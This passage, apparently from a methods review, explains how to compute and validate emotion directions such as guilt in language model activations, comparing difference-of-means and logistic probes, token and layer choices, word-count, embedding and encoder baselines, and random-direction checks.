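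These results are for 171 emotions together, so the cleaning could still remove something that matters for guilt without changing the totals much. A researcher can check by using the removed components as probes. If they rank guilty texts above calm ones of the same length and topic, they contain some of the meaning of guilt. Reporting every guilt score with and without the cleaning also takes almost no extra work.

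Subtracting the same component twice may also cause problems. A developer working with Google's small Gemma 3 1B model computed vectors for 12 emotions from 24 stories, found the two main axes along which they differed (roughly valence and arousal), and added those two directions to the model's activations to steer its writing. Early runs produced garbled text, partly in other languages. The developer thought this happened because the emotion vectors were already centred on the average of the whole dataset, so then removing a neutral direction subtracted the same shared component again.

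In the worked example, subtracting the grand mean from the guilt average once gives (1, 1, 0). Subtracting it twice gives (−2, 0, −1), which has a cosine of −0.63 with the correct vector. Adding that to a model's activations would push them away from guilt and from whatever all the stories share, including fluent English. A true projection can't overshoot like this because it removes only what is left along a direction, so repeating it changes nothing. Either the extra step in the Gemma project subtracted a fixed amount, or the explanation is incomplete. In either case, checking that all the emotion vectors still sum to zero after centring would catch a double subtraction.

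### What to compare guilt with

The recipe compares each emotion with the average of all the others. Researchers can also subtract the average of neutral texts, or of texts about one similar emotion. In the worked example, suppose neutral texts average (1, 1, 1).

| Subtracted average | Guilt vector | Shame vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral texts, (1, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1) | 0.9 |
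| All three emotions, (3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| The other emotion of the pair | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The activations are the same in every row. A published cosine between guilt and shame is therefore weak evidence of how similarly a model represents them unless the study also reports its comparison set.

Comparing guilty texts with neutral ones gives a direction that responds to guilt but also to much else. Suppose that angry texts average (4, 1, 1). Measured from the neutral average, they score 2.85 on the guilt vector in the top row, while guilty texts score 3.16. The probe would separate guilty from neutral texts very well but constantly flag angry texts as guilty. Testing it only on guilty and neutral texts would not reveal this problem.

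Comparing guilt directly with shame removes everything they have in common, including the unpleasantness. On the vector (0, 1, −1), the average guilty text scores 0.71 and the average ashamed text scores −0.71. The angry and neutral averages both score 0. This kind of direction is useful for telling guilt from shame once a text is known to contain one of them.

The average of all emotions depends on which words are on the list. Hollowell reports that 93 of Anthropic's 171 emotions fall on the unpleasant half of Gemma's main axis, which he attributes to the choice of words rather than to the model. Removing forty unpleasant words would move the average towards the pleasant end, and the guilt vector would then contain more general unpleasantness, even with the same stories about guilt.

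Some studies leave the target emotion out of the average they subtract. With equal numbers of texts per emotion, this doesn't change the direction. In the worked example, guilt minus the average of shame and joy is (1.5, 1.5, 0), which is 1.5 times (1, 1, 0).

### Difference of means and logistic regression

Everything so far uses a difference of means. The main alternative is to train a probe by logistic regression, which gives a text with activation x the probability

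P(guilt) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

and adjusts w and b until the correct labels in the training set are as probable as possible. There is usually also a penalty that keeps w short. The vector w is then the direction. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, a difference of means depends only on the centres of the two classes, while logistic regression optimises the classification of every training example. It can therefore separate the classes better when their centres are a poor guide.

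Logistic regression can separate the classes better than a difference of means because it accounts for how much each entry varies within a class. Suppose that guilty and comparison texts differ by 2 on average on each of two entries, and that the standard deviation within each class is 3 on the first entry and 1 on the second. A difference of means weights the entries equally and, if the scores follow a normal distribution, reaches an AUROC of 0.81. Logistic regression with plenty of data gives the second entry nine times the weight of the first and reaches 0.93.

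Whether this is an improvement depends on why the second entry is so steady. It might represent the core of guilt. But if a model wrote the stories, it might instead represent a stock phrase that appears in nearly all of them. Logistic regression would then put most of its weight on that phrase, while the difference of means would include it without giving it extra weight.

Small datasets make the problem worse. Gemma 2 27B has 4,608 entries per activation, so with 500 guilty and 500 comparison texts, some direction almost always separates the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many directions fit the training data equally well, and the penalty determines which one the probe learns. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that in this situation a logistic probe approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. This direction leaves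 the widest gap between the two classes and depends only on the examples at the edge of that gap. In a set of synthetic guilt stories, those examples may well be the mislabelled ones, like the diary stories that are really about humiliation. A difference of means is much less sensitive to them, since one mislabelled story among 500 shifts the average by only 1/500 of its distance from the average of the rest.

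*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measured how much this matters, though not with emotions. It repeatedly split the topics in its data into halves, computed a direction from each half, and compared the two directions. For English text in one small model, using the last token, the average cosine was 0.86 for differences of means and 0.52 for logistic probes. In a second model, the averages were 0.88 and 0.68. Differences of means aren't always reliable either. For Yoruba in the first model, their cosine was only 0.11. A high cosine also doesn't show that the direction is right, since a cliché that appears under every topic would produce one too.

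Two probes can have very different directions and still classify well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used three methods to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. Balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression, and 0.97 for a difference of means corrected for the spread within each class. Each method found a different direction, and each worked best at a different layer. So if a logistic probe for guilt works, guilty texts are separable from the comparison texts, but the probe's direction isn't necessarily the one the model uses to represent guilt.

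For emotions, the best direct comparison of trained probes and fixed directions comes from Kumar, Eilender and Anderson in *Social Priors* (October 2026), a study of how finetuning changes a model's trust in people. As a side experiment, they computed directions for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, using 3,182 Reddit comments from GoEmotions and another 796 for validation. On the validation comments, trained logistic probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.839, and fixed directions reached 0.802. Each fixed direction was the average for one emotion minus the average for the other five.

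The trained probes scored 0.037 higher, even though they were trained on fewer comments than the 5,120 entries in the model's activations. The gain is modest, though, and the training and validation comments came from the same source, which favours logistic regression. Kumar and colleagues also applied the fixed directions, without recomputing them, to 18 finetuned versions of the model, and the mean AUROC stayed between 0.790 and 0.799. This is good evidence that such directions still work after finetuning, but not that they transfer to other kinds of text. The six classes didn't include guilt or shame. Remorse, the nearest label in GoEmotions, probably counted as sadness.

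The clearest failure of transfer involves logistic regression. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to recognise which of 15 emotions a character had in model-written dialogues, including dialogues where the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues its accuracy was between 39% and 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. On natural documents its scores were very low, and the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. They suspect it overfitted to quirks of the training data. Their difference-of-means vectors did much better on natural documents, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because those vectors also came from different texts and had an easier task. The logistic probe was meant to find an emotion that a character has but isn't currently expressing.

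Logistic regression usually scores higher on texts like its training texts, while a difference of means tends to give a more repeatable direction. It is not yet known which transfers better to human writing about guilt, so it makes sense to compute both. If the logistic probe scores higher on new stories by the model that wrote the training stories, but not on another model's stories, it was probably relying on the first model's style.

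### Which tokens to use

A 200-token story produces 200 activations at every layer. Averaging them is robust, but it dilutes the emotion if only a few sentences express it. This dilution matters less for building a direction than for scoring a text, because averaging over 1,200 stories cancels much of the irrelevant variation. Sofroniew and colleagues looked at individual tokens in their training stories and found that the vectors generally activated most strongly where the story expressed or implied the emotion.

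The last token is the usual alternative, since its activation can draw on the entire text. It carries information from the text only as far as that helps to predict what comes next, so the words around the text matter. Zhang and Zhong trained probes on the last token of Reddit comments in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy was 77% with the bare comment and 81% when they placed it in the model's chat format, in which the last token comes just before the reply. A third option is to take the highest score anywhere in the text. This can find a single guilty sentence in a long document, but any token can cause a false alarm, so false alarms are more likely in long texts. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the last token separated the labels better than the maximum did. For matched texts such as the clinic stories about Nadia, the best position is the final phrase that all versions share.

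In a conversation, the two speakers may have different emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues computed separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. For each emotion, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. The vectors computed from stories resembled those for the current speaker. A guilt direction computed from stories is therefore suited to detecting the current speaker's guilt, and may miss a user's guilt while the assistant is talking.

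A researcher can build a direction from activations at one kind of token position and use it at another. Anthropic computed its vectors from averages over stories, but measured many of the published scores at a single token, the colon after "Assistant". The same threshold won't work at both, because single activations vary more than averages and some tokens have unusual activations regardless of content. The researcher therefore needs a new reference point for each position.

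### Which layer to use

Sofroniew and colleagues chose a layer two-thirds of the way through the model because their experiments suggested that early layers mostly encode the emotional tone of individual words, while later ones combine it with context. Hollowell examined this change in the most detail, across all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B. At each layer he calculated the similarity between every pair of emotion vectors and compared the resulting table with the one at layer 31. The match was about 0.9 up to layer 21, rose to 0.98 over layers 22 to 26, and stayed at 0.999 from layer 27 to layer 34. Proximity to layer 31 partly explains the closer match, but other measures changed at the same depth. The correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was below 0.5 on average in the first 22 layers and above 0.7 from layer 27 to layer 40. Arousal became a stable axis only at layer 27.

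When Hollowell applied the recipe to the fixed list of numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before the first layer, without running the model, the main axis still had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness. These numbers don't depend on context, so the vectors reflect only the choice of words in each set of stories. A guilt direction from a very early layer may therefore be little more than a weighted count of words.

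Zhang and Zhong's results seem to contradict this, since their probes performed at chance before the first layer. The results differ because Hollowell averaged over all the tokens in the story, while Zhang and Zhong used only the last token, which before the first layer contains no information about the rest of the text. Accuracy rose quickly in later layers and peaked at different depths in their two models. Their probes were small two-layer networks, so these figures are only a rough guide for linear probes.

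*Emotion2Skill* (2026) tested linear directions for all 27 emotions in GoEmotions, including remorse and embarrassment, at seven layers of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy across the 27 emotions was 16% at layer 16, 24% at layer 18, 22% at layer 20, 31% at layer 22, 37% at layer 24, 34% at layer 26 and 35% at layer 28. Because accuracy did not rise steadily to its peak at layer 24, a researcher who tried only layers 18 and 20 would conclude that it was already falling.

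| Study | Model | Measure | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | Stability of the similarities among 171 vectors | 27–34 of 46 |
| *Emotion2Skill* | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy of directions, 27 emotions | 24 of 36 |
| Zhang and Zhong | Qwen3-4B | Accuracy of two-layer networks, six emotions and neutral | 27 of 36 |
| Zhang and Zhong | LLaMA 3.2-3B | Accuracy of two-layer networks, six emotions and neutral | 14 of 28 |
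| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | AUROC of logistic probes, six emotions | 22–24 of 64 |

Two-thirds of the way through the model is a reasonable first guess, but the best layers in Qwen3-32B were only a little over a third of the way through. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that valence appears in early layers of Gemma 4 E4B but builds up through the late layers of Apertus 8B. Size can matter too, even within one family of models. Hollowell looked for the layer where each emotion vector ranks its own word among the top 10,000 of Gemma's 256,000 tokens. The typical emotion reached that rank from the first layer in the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but only at layer 23, halfway through, in those with 27 billion.

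Since the best layer varies, researchers usually try many and keep the one with the highest score, which makes that score too high. Suppose a guilt probe has a true AUROC of 0.70 at all 64 layers of a model, and the test set has 150 guilty and 150 comparison texts. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 64 measured AUROCs would average about 0.77. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. The figure of 0.839 for Qwen3-32B has this weakness, because Kumar and colleagues chose blocks 22 to 24 using the probes' performance on the validation comments.

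To avoid this problem, the researcher divides the texts into three parts, keeping each topic within a single part. The researcher computes directions on the first part, uses the second to choose the layer, the token position and the strength of any penalty, and tests the directions once on the third. The researcher can instead fix the layer before seeing any results. Hollowell registered in advance that he would use the layer two-thirds of the way through each of his six Gemma models, rounded to the nearest whole number. For the smallest model this was 17.33 before rounding, so he registered layer 17 for the main analysis and layer 18 as a check.

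The texts used to choose the layer should also match the purpose of the probe. A layer that separates guilt from joy may do so by valence alone, which some models represent in early layers. The difference between guilt and shame could emerge much later, as arousal does in Gemma. Choosing the layer for a guilt probe therefore requires texts about shame, regret and embarrassment as well as neutral texts.

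## Comparing the probe with word-count baselines

A guilt probe can score well on held-out texts without revealing anything about the language model. Guilty texts contain words such as "sorry", "fault" and "forgive" more often than other texts, and a classifier that only counts words can use that difference too. Researchers therefore test a word-count classifier on the same texts and measure how much better the probe performs. For emotion labels in general, word counts achieve most of a probe's performance. For guilt, the available scores come mainly from text classifiers, which still have considerable room for improvement.

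### Building a fair word count

A bag-of-words baseline counts how often each vocabulary word occurs in a text and ignores word order. TF-IDF then shrinks the counts of words that occur in most texts. Its simplest form multiplies each count by ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. If 990 of 1,000 texts contain "the" and 20 contain "apologise", the multipliers are 0.01 and 3.9, so a single "apologise" counts for 3.9 and a dozen occurrences of "the" count for 0.12. Logistic regression then learns one weight per word, just as a logistic probe learns one weight per entry of the activation.

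*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses typical settings. It counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and drops any that occur in only one text or in more than 95% of them. It also gives repeated uses of a word less weight, so ten uses count 3.3 times as much as one. Pairs are useful for detecting guilt because "my fault", "should have" and "not guilty" mean something that their separate words don't, although pairs still miss the negation in "not in the least guilty".

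Many text classifiers also delete very common words. This is a mistake when detecting guilt, because standard lists of common words include "I", "my", "not" and "should". Deleting the words on such a list reduces both "I should not have left him" and "He left" to "left".

The word count also needs the same test as the probe. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), a study of the steps in models' reasoning, used the same labels, class balancing and split by question for its word counts and probes. For synthetic guilt stories, both methods should be tested on the same held-out topics. If the word count were tested on an easier random split, it could succeed by memorising plots, which would make the probe's advantage look too small. In that study the probes did better overall in all three models, but word counts slightly beat them on one kind of step, which, like an apology, tends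 to be worded in stock phrases.

A weak baseline makes the probe look too good. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the probe for the smaller model reached an AUROC of 0.814. Logistic regression on features of the text reached 0.755, and a more flexible classifier on the same features reached 0.778. The probe's advantage was about 0.06 over the first and 0.04 over the second. It makes sense to try more than one text classifier, and to tune the penalty on large weights as carefully for each as for the probe.

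The comparison also depends on the amount of training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained a word-count classifier to detect toxic messages, and its AUROC rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled texts to 0.904 with about 5,000. A word-count classifier can't use "contrite" unless the word appears in its training texts. A probe starts from activations in which "contrite" is probably already represented similarly to "remorseful". With only a few hundred guilty texts, some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from how the activations represent synonyms, not from how they represent situations.

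### Stronger baselines, and what beating them shows

The weakest baseline is a lexicon count, which counts the words in a text that are on a fixed list (such as guilt, remorse, ashamed and sorry) and needs no training. It scores the passage about Martin 1 because of the guilty verdict, and all three clinic stories about Nadia 0. A trained word count is stronger because it can also learn from "clinic" or "waited".

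A probe on the model's input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer, is a word count in disguise. If e(t) is the embedding of token t, and the probe projects the average embedding of T tokens onto a direction w, the score is

w · [e(1) + … + e(T)] / T = [w·e(1) + … + w·e(T)] / T

In a linear probe on the token embeddings, each token contributes a fixed amount, whatever surrounds it. Unlike TF-IDF, the probe must give similar weights to tokens with similar embeddings, which helps with synonyms. If a probe at a later layer does better, the improvement must come from what the layers computed from the tokens.

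The strongest text-only baseline here is a text encoder, a separate neural network trained to represent the meaning of a whole text as one list of numbers. An encoder can handle negation, word order and implication, so it may itself represent guilt well.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a better score for the probe shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon count | Words on a fixed list | The probe responds to more than the listed words |
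| TF-IDF with logistic regression | All words and pairs in the training texts | Word frequencies, as learned from this amount of data, don't account for the score |
| Probe on input embeddings | A fixed weight for every token, similar for similar tokens | The model's layers add something to the separate tokens |
| Text encoder | The whole text, in context | The activations contain something useful that this encoder lacks |

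Linear probes on a language model's activations don't always beat classifiers built on text encoders. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, sorted 636 short sentences into seven tiers, from "collapse", which covers despair and self-blame, to "unity". Linear classifiers on four text encoders identified the correct tier 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 62% for a linear probe on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-3B. But the probe beat three of the four encoders at predicting a continuous score for the same sentences, so losing to an encoder at one task is weak evidence about what a model represents.

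Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, give the best example of what an encoder comparison can add. They trained linear probes to predict which tasks a model would choose over others, and trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder. The probes on both of their models predicted choices better than the encoder probe did, but an encoder may simply be worse at such predictions. A more informative test used 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower on average than harmless ones, but 1.15 higher when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. On the encoder, which received the same conversations, harmful tasks scored 3.23 lower without the evil character and still scored 1.01 lower with it.

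The encoder's difference shrank but never changed sign. Telling the model to lie did reverse the encoder's scores for true and false statements, so the encoder can respond to instructions. The probe's reversal therefore probably reflects how the model itself evaluates tasks in character, although a better encoder might reproduce the reversal.

How much a comparison with an encoder matters depends on what a high guilt reading is taken to mean. If it means that a character feels guilty, a good encoder may detect this from the text as well as any probe, so a tie would be unsurprising. The probe should have an advantage in predicting whether the model is about to write a guilty reply, because that also depends on the model, whose activations the probe reads.

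### How much word counts recover

Bollepally and colleagues' October 2026 study has the most complete comparison for emotions, but its ten emotions don't include guilt or shame. They studied Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. For every method, they used the same 3,200 short descriptions from EmpatheticDialogues for training and the same 800 for testing. They chose the layer and the penalties by cross-validation within the training texts.

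| Method | Accuracy on held-out texts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest class average, best layer | 52.1% |
| Probe on input embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 54.6% |
| Logistic probe at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The word-count baseline's accuracy was 44.6 points above chance and the probe's was 53.6 points above, so word counts achieve about 83% of the probe's above-chance accuracy. Random variation is unlikely to explain the nine-point gap, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points with 800 test texts. The input embeddings scored almost the same as word counts, which suggests that failing to recognize synonyms wasn't the baseline's main weakness. The improvement appears only after the model's layers have combined the words.

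The 83% shouldn't be read as the share of the probe's performance that comes from word counting, because the two methods may be right about different texts. The figure also depends on the dataset, in which people often name the emotion or use a similar word. For example, one of the "afraid" texts contains "scared" and one of the "grateful" texts contains "thankful".

The 52.1% result is less encouraging for guilt vectors. It comes from assigning each text to the emotion with the nearest average activation, a method closely related to the difference of means used to compute most emotion vectors. This method did no better than word counts, although logistic regression on the same activations clearly beat them. A study that computes a guilt vector by difference of means therefore can't assume it will get the same nine-point gain.

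The gain also depends on which emotions are being separated. Bollepally and colleagues trained a separate probe and word count for each pair of emotions and reported some of the results. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the word count's errors that the probe removed.

| Pair | Word count | Probe | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furious and grateful | 87.5% | 98.0% | 84% |
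| Sad and hopeful | 88.1% | 97.5% | 79% |
| Devastated and sad | 66.7% | 75.5% | 26% |
| Angry and furious | 57.2% | 60.9% | 9% |
| Afraid and terrified | 61.4% | 60.3% | none |

The probe removed most of the word-count baseline's errors between very different emotions, but few of those between similar ones. Guilt and joy would probably behave like the very different pairs. The result for guilt and shame is harder to predict, because "afraid" and "terrified" differ mostly in strength, while guilt and shame are supposed to differ in kind. EmpatheticDialogues has descriptions of both, so the same comparison would be easy to run.

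Results for other concepts vary just as much. In May 2026, Lee and Kondor compared word counts with probes trained on one model and transferred to others without new labels. On toxic messages, word counts reached an AUROC of 0.90, and a probe in the original model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.98. On jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), word counts reached 0.98 and the probe 0.97, so the probe offered no improvement. On the sentiment of film reviews, word counts reached 0.83, while the probes reached about 0.97 both in the original model and after transfer. Lee and Kondor attribute these differences to the distinctive vocabulary of insults and jailbreaks, whereas sentiment depends on combinations like "not bad".

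Word counts can probably detect some expressions of guilt but not others. Explicit apologies have a vocabulary almost as distinctive as that of insults. A man who keeps changing the subject when his brother's name comes up may feel just as guilty, but no single word indicates it. Word counts will therefore look sufficient on a dataset of apologies but not on a dataset of stories like this one.

### Guilt classifiers that use only text

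Researchers worked on detecting guilt from text alone before emotion vectors. *Leveraging the power of transformers for guilt detection in text* (Meque, Angel and colleagues, 2024) uses VIC, a dataset of 4,622 texts drawn from earlier collections of posts on the emotion-sharing site Vent, ISEAR reports and suicide notes. Half the texts are labeled as guilt and the rest as one of 27 other emotions. An earlier study had applied classic machine learning to the same dataset, but Meque and colleagues fine-tuned small transformers, so their classifiers are stronger than word counts and closer to the text encoders above.

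Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that express guilt with the share of texts expressing guilt that the classifier flags. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on this dataset. BERT, a 2018 model, scored 0.74, its successor RoBERTa scored 0.76, and GuiltBERT, a version of BERT fine-tuned on posts expressing guilt, scored 0.77.

The ranking of the three is unreliable because the test set has only 463 texts, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.02. GuiltBERT also trained on random posts from Vent, which supplied part of VIC, so its training data may include some of the test texts. Even networks that read the whole text misclassified nearly a quarter of the examples, so these labels are much harder to recover than toxicity or jailbreaking. Some of the errors may come from the labels, because people who post on Vent choose their own labels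 and may not explain what they feel guilty about.

Meque and colleagues also trained the models to distinguish the seven emotions in ISEAR, with average F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.63. GuiltBERT sometimes confused guilt with shame and disgust. The scores for single emotions are hard to trust because BERT scored 0.75 on shame and RoBERTa 0.45, although their averages differ by only 0.03. This suggests that the rows for one model may be mixed up. Preprocessing the ISEAR texts also removed common words, and with them much of the grammar that expresses self-blame.

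All three models are small and old by current standards, and a recent text encoder would probably do better. The useful comparison for a guilt probe is with a word count and a recent encoder on the same split of VIC. A probe that reached 0.77 there would match the fine-tuned classifiers of 2024, but that score alone would not be evidence that it detects anything they miss.

### Probes on texts without emotion words

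Another approach is to remove the words that make counting effective. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) did this in the March 2026 experiment that preceded AIPsy-Affect. One set of texts had 80 personal reports from crowd-enVENT with explicit emotion words, ten for each of Plutchik's eight primary emotions. The other had 96 vignettes that convey the same emotions through the situation alone. For each emotion, there were four vignettes on each of three topics. In one grief vignette, a woman sits at a kitchen table set for two, opposite a photograph and a small urn. The experiment also used 96 neutral texts on the same topics.

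Keeman ran both sets through Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained two worked examples, the text to classify, and the word "Answer" followed by a colon. Keeman trained logistic probes on each layer's activation at that colon. The worked examples used emotion words, but a check on one model without them gave nearly identical results.

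Probes separated the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models and reached that level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. To test whether the probes had only learned to detect vivid writing, Keeman scored 24 further neutral texts with as much sensory detail as the vignettes. The probe assigned these texts an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional and classified none as emotional.

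Identifying which of the eight emotions a text conveys was harder without emotion words:

| Model | Trained and tested on texts with emotion words | Trained and tested on vignettes | Trained on texts with emotion words, tested on vignettes | Trained on vignettes, tested on texts with emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction-trained | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
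| Llama 8B, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 9B, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

AUROC fell by 1% to 7% without emotion words, and by less in the larger models. Keeman concludes that models detect emotional significance without keywords but partly rely on them to identify the emotion. Experiments that disabled parts of the network were consistent with this. In the smallest instruction-trained model, disabling a layer's attention (the part that draws on earlier tokens) reduced accuracy by more than 20% for only one of the 16 layers when the texts had emotion words, but for 12 layers on the vignettes, which had none. In the larger models, at most one layer had that large an effect on either set. A small model apparently has to combine much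 more information when no word names the emotion.

The last two columns matter most for anyone who plans to use a guilt direction on new text. Probes trained on texts with emotion words and tested on the vignettes always did worse than probes trained on the vignettes and tested on texts with emotion words. Keeman takes this as a sign that keyword-free texts yield a purer emotion signal. But the texts with emotion words might just be easier to classify, or training on 96 texts might work better than training on 80. Either way, a guilt probe trained on texts that contain the word "guilty" is likely to lose accuracy on texts that don't.

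The experiment is strong evidence that these probes do more than detect emotion words, though other vocabulary may still help them, as in AIPsy-Affect. Keeman checked the vignettes against lists of 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions and about 35 words each for pleasant and unpleasant, and argues that no bag-of-words sentiment classifier could explain the probes' success. But these lists only provide a lexicon count, which is the weakest baseline.

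The split also lets a probe benefit from words that go with a topic. Keeman used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the texts and tests on the rest, in rotation. Each fold contains only two or three of the 12 vignettes for an emotion, so the four on any one topic can't all be in the same fold. Every test vignette therefore had at least one other vignette on the same emotion and topic in the training set. Keeman separately tested whether activations group by emotion across topics. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but Keeman estimates that they had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting effects of the size observed. It is therefore still unclear whether the eight-way probes learned emotions or topics.

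The loss of 1% to 7% is also hard to attribute to keywords alone. Crowd workers wrote one set and a single clinical psychologist wrote the other, so the two also differ in style. Nobody independent checked whether readers feel the intended emotions. Keeman compares the eight-way AUROC scores with a chance level of 12.5%, but that is the chance level for accuracy, and the chance level for AUROC is 0.5.

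The eight emotions don't include guilt or shame. Ecstasy and terror differ in valence, and rage and grief usually arise in different situations, but guilt and shame can arise from the same event. The eight-way scores therefore probably overestimate how well a probe would tell guilt from shame without emotion words. The 1.000 result also doesn't indicate how well a probe would separate them, because a probe for "something emotional is happening" would respond to both.

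### Implied guilt and a changing number

Sofroniew and colleagues use twelve prompts that each imply an emotion. The guilt prompt, about a forgotten birthday, doesn't contain the word "guilt" but ends "I feel terrible". A list of guilt words would miss it, but a trained word count needs only "forgot", "birthday" and "terrible" to score guilt above most of the other eleven emotions, especially if its training stories include forgotten birthdays. The vector may therefore be detecting vocabulary. Two simple checks are to delete the last sentence and see whether the vector's score stays high, and to run the word count on all twelve prompts.

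Their templates in which only a number changes, such as the Tylenol dose, are much harder for a word count. The words are the same at every dose, so a lexicon count gives every version the same score. For TF-IDF, the versions differ only in the number, which may not have appeared in the training data. Even a probe on the input embeddings gives "8,000" the same weight whether it refers to milligrams or steps walked. If the "terrified" score rises with the dose but not with the number of steps, the model must have combined the number with what it counts.

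A template for guilt might read, "I told my father I'd ring him back in ten minutes. That was N days ago." The guilt score should be higher when N is 90 than when N is 1. Fear for the father and shame about being a bad son might also rise, so the test would need to include the fear and shame vectors. To check that the guilt score doesn't simply rise with larger numbers, the test would also need templates in which a larger number means less guilt, such as the number of times the speaker has visited a friend in hospital.

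Templates cover only a narrow range of situations, so a broader version of the test uses texts whose vocabulary is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that detect which capabilities a request calls for, using 220 requests with deceptive wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified the property that each request was designed to disguise 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or a text encoder. For guilt, the comparison texts would include guilty verdicts, guilty pleasures and "what a shame", and the positive examples would include guilt that nobody names. The size of the gap wouldn't carry over to ordinary text, because the researcher has chosen texts on which word counts fail.

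### When the probe only ties

A guilt probe and a word count could both reach an AUROC of 0.85 for several reasons, so equal scores would not show that the model has no concept of guilt beyond guilt words.

The test texts may be too easy. If every guilty text says "I feel guilty" and no comparison text does, the probe and the word-count baseline will both be nearly perfect, whatever else the model represents. The labels may also be too noisy for any method to do better. In EmpatheticDialogues, people who chose "afraid" and people who chose "terrified" may have described much the same experiences, in which case neither method could score far above 60%.

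A probe may fail to beat a word-count baseline because the probing method is poorly chosen. In Bollepally and colleagues' study, the nearest-average method scored slightly below the word count, while the logistic probe scored nine points above it on the same texts and model. The nearest-average result alone would have given no sign that the activations contain more than word frequencies. A poor choice of layer or token can also cause a probe to miss a concept.

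A probe and a word count can also get the same score while making different errors. If each classifies 80 of 100 texts correctly, they may fail on the same 20 texts or on two separate groups of 20. In the second case, at least one of them is right about every text. To find out, a researcher can train a classifier that combines the word count with the probe's score and see whether it does better on held-out texts. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports that adding the probe's score raised the text classifier's AUROC by about 0.04 in both models. Reading the texts on which the two methods disagree is even more useful. If the probe does better on texts that express guilt without naming it and worse on formulaic apologies, it has probably captured something that the average score doesn't show.

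If the probe and the word-count baseline perform equally well, the model may still represent guilt, but the result doesn't support the claim that the probe detects it. If the only aim is to find texts that express guilt, the word count is then the better tool, because it runs without a language model and anyone can look up the weight it gives to "sorry".

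## Comparing the direction with random directions and shuffled labels

A guilt probe that beats a word count uses something in the activations besides word frequencies, but its performance may not depend on the guilt direction. If the guilty texts are longer than the comparison texts, their activations can differ in many directions, and almost any direction may then separate them. A word count can miss this because many implementations scale the counts to cancel out length. To test for it, the researcher runs a random-direction baseline, which keeps the same texts and activations but replaces the guilt direction with hundreds of random ones, and compares the AUROCs.

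### Why random directions can score well

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine beyond ±0.05 is rare. Since the same is true of a random direction and the guilt direction, one might expect the random direction to rank texts no better than chance.

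How well a direction ranks texts depends on how far apart it puts the two classes, relative to the spread within each. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by Δ, then

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two texts, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. If guilty texts average 3, comparison texts average 2 and σ is 2, the AUROC is Φ(0.354), or 0.64.

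Suppose first that activations vary equally along all 4,096 axes and the averages of the two classes are two standard deviations apart. The direction from one average to the other has an AUROC of 0.92. The averages are only 1/64 as far apart along a typical random direction, so its AUROC is 0.51.

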